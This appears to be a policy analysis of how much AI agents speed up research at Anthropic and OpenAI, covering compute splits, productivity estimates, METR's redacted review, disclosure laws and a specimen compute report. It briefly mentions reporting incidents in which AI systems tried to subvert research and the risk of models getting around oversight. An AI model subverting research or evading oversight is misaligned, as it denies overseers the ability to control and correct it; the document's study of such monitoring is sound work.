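The estimate of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research depends on how easily the company could get more compute. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, Tadepalli assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same as the last. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic buys less compute and AI accounts for more of the speedup. But by Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

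Anthropic's accounts suggest that its development compute grew a lot. If its gross margin was 70%, it spent about $2.1 billion on development compute in the second quarter of 2026 and $4.8 billion in the third, compared with an average of about $1 billion a quarter in 2025. But the margin is a guess, and part of the third-quarter increase came from higher prices. Growth in development compute could also explain an acceleration only if it was faster than before, and the earlier growth rate is unclear.

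Tadepalli's argument matters for the compute split even if his percentages are wrong. A company that expands its experiments as fast as its use of agents can automate a lot of research while the agents' share of its compute hardly changes. It is also debatable whether the extra experiments should count as a cause separate from AI. If Anthropic bought the compute for them only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra experiments.

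### From code output to research

Kwa estimated that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. To get this figure, Kwa made an assumption about how well extra code can replace a researcher's other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and then checked whether a different assumption would change the result.

Let s be how many times faster a researcher codes per hour with AI, and let ε be the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, the other half has not sped up, and researchers divide their time in the best way, then

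productivity gain = [½ × s^(ε − 1) + ½]^(1/(ε − 1))

growth in code output = s^ε × (productivity gain)^(1 − ε).

The following results use a value of 8 for the growth in code output. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the first formula becomes the square root of s.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
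| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gain is almost the same in every row. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend most of the time they save on that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding 23 times as fast. Kwa considers that speed-up implausibly high. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. Anthropic could narrow the range of possible speed-ups by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding.

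The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. People also use AI to write programs that they wouldn't have written by hand and that add little to the research. Nate Rush, who also works at METR, objects that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8 times.

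| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Productivity gain per researcher | Speed-up of research, with no extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth as much as before | 8.0 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Rush's objection | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa replies that longer programs can't explain most of the recent increase. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so length could explain the later growth only if programs had kept getting longer. This is a good answer about length, but it is weaker on the value of the code, because people may write more low-value code as it becomes easier to produce, or code more than is useful because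 they enjoy working with agents.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from faster progress to more productive researchers. Better software and more training compute both improve models. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's result, Cotra uses 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and experiment compute doesn't grow any faster, labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of that number. Good ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings the estimate to about 10 times. This is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls but far above Kwa's 2.8.

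The gap is much smaller if Tadepalli is right about experiments. When labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, research speeds up by that factor, so researchers need to be only 2.5 to 3 times as productive for software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That matches Kwa's figure, although his data end in June and METR's continue to October. The calculation also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Even so, the same doubling of progress could come from researchers who are three or ten times as productive, depending on how much extra compute they had for experiments.

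### What OpenAI's agents complete

OpenAI estimates that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

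In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail at those more often than at tasks with a clear outcome, the published rates are too high.

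The completion rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, and OpenAI reports that its researchers now delegate longer and higher-level work more often. If researchers start by giving agents 100 easy tasks, then add 200 hard ones as the agents improve, the completion rate could fall despite the improvement.

| | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Overall completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
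| Before | 40 of 100 | None delegated | 40% |
| After | 60 of 100 | 60 of 200 | 40% |

The agents have become much better at easy tasks and complete three times as many tasks in total, but their overall completion rate hasn't changed. The rate can also rise when agents have not improved. If they complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, an even mix gives a rate of 40%. Researchers might then learn to stop delegating most of the hard tasks. If they assign 50 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, the rate rises to 53%.

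Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect, because monitoring a run for three hours is a very different job from writing inference code for three hours. A company could keep the mix fixed by calculating a rate for each kind of task and weighting the rates by March's proportions in every later month. It could also run new agents on a stored set of March's tasks, although these would gradually become less like current research.

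The doubling at OpenAI probably reflects more than a change in the mix of tasks. If inference code was the kind of work that agents did worst in October, and the 25% also holds for two-to-four-hour tasks, no mix of tasks at October's success rates would give a figure as low as March's 23%. In that case, agents must have improved at something, unless researchers had started to pick easier tasks within each kind. OpenAI's account of growing delegation suggests that they had started to pick harder ones.

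METR ran into a related problem in a follow-up to its early 2025 experiment. The follow-up again required developers to do some of their tasks without AI, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work that way. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Its time measurements were also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, as most of OpenAI's researchers now do.

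OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agent grew over the same period, but that its available compute also grew significantly. Extra chips would allow more experiments even if nobody used an agent. A small ablation and a large trial also each count as one experiment, so a shift towards smaller experiments would raise the number. Reporting experiments per unit of experiment compute, grouped by experiment size, would separate some of these causes.

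The closest match to METR's measure is OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index, which OpenAI's November report lists among the outputs as "OpenAI ECI". It measures the resulting models instead of the activity that went into them. But a model's score also reflects training compute, data and every other improvement, so a faster rise would still need the kind of investigation METR carried out at Anthropic. Scores on two in-house indexes may not be comparable if the companies use different benchmarks or assumptions about difficulty.

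### Agent use has grown faster than progress

Agent use has risen far faster than any of these measures of progress. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents rose about 170-fold, from about $14 in late March to $2,400 in October, while the share of tasks that agents completed without help doubled. At Anthropic, progress roughly doubled in speed. Even the highest figure for progress, from the Slack polls, was only 12-fold.

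Most of the agents' compute was not necessarily wasted, because agent use started close to zero, and a large multiple of it can still be a modest addition to the work that people do. Use of agents at OpenAI rose elevenfold, from about half an agent-workday per researcher to 5.7. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a person's day, total labour per researcher, counting the researcher's own day, would have risen from 1.5 days to 6.7, a factor of about 4.5. With Kwa's weight for labour and no extra compute, research would go 2.3 times as fast. If it takes eight or nine agent-workdays to replace one human day, as OpenAI's staff survey implied, labour rose only by a factor of about 1.6, and research would go 1.3 times as fast.

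The elevenfold increase in running time fits a speed-up of 30% or of 130%, depending on how much an agent's time contributes to research. To use the compute split as a measure of speed, someone would have to estimate that contribution from cases where both the agents' compute and the pace of research are known. OpenAI's detailed figures on agent use can't be combined with METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, because the two companies may differ. OpenAI may have had more compute for experiments than Anthropic, or agents that did more with each hour.

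The companies also measure automation differently. Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of its research and development covers all such work. OpenAI's 46% is the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help, counting only tasks that someone chose to give to an agent. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half of all their tasks of that length, agents would complete 23% of the total without help. If they delegated 90%, agents would complete 41%. Neither number could be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because Claude can "lead" a task under human supervision, while OpenAI counts only tasks completed without help.

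Using one company's data would avoid differences in how companies define their measures. Anthropic has published a snapshot of its compute allocation along with its other measures, and OpenAI reports agent use alongside its index. But agent use, experiment compute and model quality all rose during 2026, so almost any two of them would appear related. A useful calibration would need the same measures over several years, including periods when agent use grew much faster or slower than experiment compute.

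## Reporting the figures and verifying them

Only the AI companies have the job logs and account records needed to work out the full split of their compute. Everyone else depends on what a company publishes, tells a regulator in confidence, or lets an inspector see. Chan and colleagues rate the split as highly sensitive because it reveals both how much compute a company has and how productive its research is. In 2024 many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for pre-training.

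A change in the split can reveal as much as the shares themselves. If a company moved a fifth of its development compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, rivals would guess that its reinforcement learning experiments had gone well, and they could copy the decision without running the experiments. Reporting only three or four broad categories would reveal much less. Chan and colleagues similarly consider the capital share only moderately sensitive, because it reveals the basic structure of research spending but no specific techniques.

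### Confidential reports and public figures

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting and possibly publish totals for the whole industry. They name four metrics as good candidates: the compute split, the capital share, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research.

Industry totals keep each company's figure private only if enough companies report. If only two reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. With five, each could work out only the sum of the other four.

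But a total for five companies can also hide an important change at one of them. Suppose research agents use 5% of the compute at each of the five developers whose chips Epoch AI has counted, and then the proportion at Anthropic doubles to 10%. Anthropic had about 19% of the five companies' compute at the end of 2025, so the combined figure would rise only from 5% to 6%. A regulator would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if it published only the total.

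Alternatively, each company could publish an index of the growth in its agents' share of compute. If the share rose from 2% to 5%, the index would rise from 100 to 250, and rivals would learn neither the share nor the number of chips. But readers couldn't tell whether agents used a trivial part of the company's compute or most of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more measurement. OpenAI has said that companies should be required to track progress towards self-improving AI, which they could do without publishing anything. Anthropic goes further, arguing that the public needs more information while the world considers slowing the development of frontier AI. Published figures would let independent researchers find mistakes that a small regulator might miss. A legal duty to publish would also stop a company from dropping a measure once the results became embarrassing.

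The main argument against publication is that it might speed up the research it is meant to monitor. A company that saw a competitor's agents take 20% of research compute might decide to give its own agents more. Publication also gives companies a reason to misstate the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A company that sells coding agents or its own shares might prefer to overstate it. Confidential reporting removes most of the reason to overstate, but a company that fears intervention would still have a reason to understate.

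### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best example of outside access so far. In it, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic let it see, which includes forecasts for a future model and metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential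 information that could accelerate other AI developers.

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and described other redactions where they mattered. Readers can tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence, but not how strong that evidence is. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

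METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety research. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. An inspector with a legal right to the data would face less of this risk.

Britain's Parliament has since tried to see the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026)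 replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that the need to keep commercial secrets out of print does not justify withholding them from a committee that can read them in confidence.

Byrne's request is close to what Chan and colleagues propose, but it covers only a single document. A company might be more willing to give its secrets to an agency with secure systems and a legal duty of confidentiality than to a committee of politicians. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

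### When the public version says less

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and had access to the private version. The public version gave the speed-up from AI as less than a factor of 2, and the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

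The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy also sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of speed. METR calculated a figure of almost 2 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

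A compute split could mislead in the same way. If a company estimates that agents use 9.7% of its compute, with a range of 8% to 12%, it could truthfully publish "less than 10%". Publishing the estimate and its range would avoid this.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found problems with the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

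The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. When a report only summarizes unpublished evidence, readers may not realize that something is missing, as they would with a blacked-out paragraph.

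Anthropic now plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor its published metrics, including the allocation of compute. Using several organisations makes the monitoring less dependent on any one of them being willing to criticise the company. How useful their monitoring is will depend largely on whether Anthropic can still redact their findings.

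### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring compute figures. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must document each model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. If training a model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

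The Act counts compute for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's guidelines broadly follow the same principle, so they don't count compute for tests that only measure the model. The rule covers the computation that goes into the model itself. It probably doesn't cover compute used by an agent that writes the training code, and it clearly doesn't cover compute used to serve customers.

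The figure also describes only one model, not the whole company. Failed experiments and models that are never released could use most of a company's development compute without appearing in any model's documentation. Total training compute is an imprecise guide even to what a single model can do because, as Epoch AI notes, some training methods add more capability per unit of compute than others.

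California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight (quoted in Chan et al.). Developers must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests. A company can comply without giving any compute figures, but adding a figure for internal inference compute to these confidential reports would be a small change.

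President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, but it didn't cover internal inference either, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed principles for AI safety legislation. White says they include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) to keep people involved.

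The compute split would be a bad measure for enforcing a speed limit on AI research, because the AI agents' share of compute can fall while research speeds up. A regulator could still use a sharp rise in internal inference as a reason to request other records.

### Telling training from inference

A cloud provider can partly check what its customer reports by measuring how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. It may also see records of the jobs. An inspector could ask for the same information.

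In a large training run, thousands of chips work through a batch of data together, exchange results and start again, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. It dips for longer when the run saves its progress or stops because of a fault. Requests from customers start at different times, so their effects on power mostly average out, though total use usually follows the customers' day. These patterns can easily become hard to tell apart, because agents can work all night and a company can run experiments on chips that its customers aren't using. Data-centre operators also have their own reasons to smooth out the swings from training, which strain the power supply.

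Network traffic also gives a clue to whether chips are being used for training or inference. Chips training a model with 100 billion parameters may have to combine about 200 gigabytes of adjustments at each step, if each adjustment takes two bytes. A group of chips that writes 10,000 tokens a second for customers sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text a second. But a large model may be spread over many chips, which then exchange a lot of data even during inference. An inspector should therefore be cautious about treating heavy traffic between chips as a sign of training. Very light traffic is better evidence of inference, or of many small experiments.

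Reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and evaluation are harder to identify from either signal because they consist largely of inference. An inspector could easily mistake them for serving customers.

Job records are more informative, but the developer writes them. The researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory could rely on job names because nobody was trying to deceive them. A cloud provider may not have such records. If a developer rents whole machines for months and runs its own scheduler, the provider sees only that the machines are busy.

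The physical signals can't reliably separate internal from external inference, the distinction that matters most here, because both can run on the same chip in the same second. Estimating internal inference by subtraction doesn't work well either. Suppose an inspector uses power and traffic to estimate that inference takes 55% of a company's compute, give or take 5 percentage points, and billing records show that customers use 50% of the company's compute. Internal inference could then be anywhere from zero to 10%.

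Random checks of the company's own records would be much more precise. An inspector could pick 1,000 chip-hours at random from the quarter and ask the company to show what the chip was doing in each one. For a chip that was serving requests, the inspector would also pick one request at random and look up who sent it. If research agents used 5% of the chip-hours, the sample would usually put their share between 3.6% and 6.4%. The work would be manageable because a few large jobs take most of the chip time, so many of the sampled hours would come from the same jobs.

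Random checks also discourage false labels. If a company had falsely labelled 5% of its chip-hours, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chip-hours. The inspector would still need access to enough of the job's code or logs to recognise the false label.

The sample must also come from a complete list of chips. Outside estimates of a company's total compute, such as Epoch AI's, would reveal only a large omission. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI extends more than a quarter above and below the central figure, so a company could easily leave out a tenth of its chips without being noticed. An inspector could check the list more precisely against cloud bills and electricity meter readings, and auditors already examine the compute expense in a listed company's accounts.

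### A specimen quarterly report

The report below is for an invented company that used a billion chip-hours in the quarter. It converts every type of chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, based on a random sample of jobs and logs that staff labelled by hand.

| Use | What it includes | Million chip-hours (range) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
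| Final training runs | All stages behind released models, including the attempts generated in reinforcement learning | 100 (98–103) | 35% |
| Experiments | Trials, ablations, failed runs and unreleased models, whether a person or an agent launched them | 280 (265–295) | 25% |
| Synthetic data | Text and practice tasks that models generate for training | 40 (35–46) | 20% |
| Evaluation | Tests of skill and safety | 20 (16–25) | 10% |
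| Research agents | Inference for research staff and the agents they direct | 50 (43–58) | 12% |
| Other staff | Inference for product, legal, sales and other staff | 30 (24–37) | 12% |
| Monitoring | Models that check the company's own agents | 10 (9–11) | 12% |
| Customers | All external inference, including free users and safety screening | 420 (410–430) | 18% |
| Idle | Chips that were waiting for work or under repair | 50 (48–52) | – |

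Readers can use the last column to convert chip-hours into FLOP. Research agents used 0.12 chip-hours for every chip-hour that went to customers, but only 0.08 FLOP for every FLOP that went to customers. Readers who prefer a broader definition of internal inference can add the row for other staff, which raises the ratios to 0.19 and 0.13.

The company should also state whether its figures include models it serves through another company's cloud. When it releases a model, it should move that model's training run out of the experiments category and correct the figures for earlier quarters. If it changes a definition, it should publish at least one quarter's figures under both the old and new definitions.

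A second table gives the context needed to interpret a change.

| | Previous quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents, million chip-hours | 30 | 50 |
| Customers, million chip-hours | 350 | 420 |
| Research staff | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Chip-hours for a fixed set of agent tasks (previous quarter = 100) | 100 | 80 |
| Share of experiment compute in jobs that agents launched | 25% | 40% |

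The agents used 67% more chip-hours, but each task needed 20% fewer, so they did about 2.1 times as many tasks. After adjusting for the new staff, that is about twice as many per researcher. The tables can't show how much of the extra work was worth doing, so the company could also check a random sample of tasks and report the share whose results someone used.

A regulator would get both tables in full. The public version could merge the rows into four shares: 44% for development, 9% for internal inference and monitoring, 42% for customers and 5% idle. Rivals would learn little about the company's methods from these shares. They would learn even less if the company delayed publication, but the figures could then be badly out of date. If agent use doubled every month, as it recently did at OpenAI, it would grow eightfold during a delay of one quarter and 64-fold during a delay of two.
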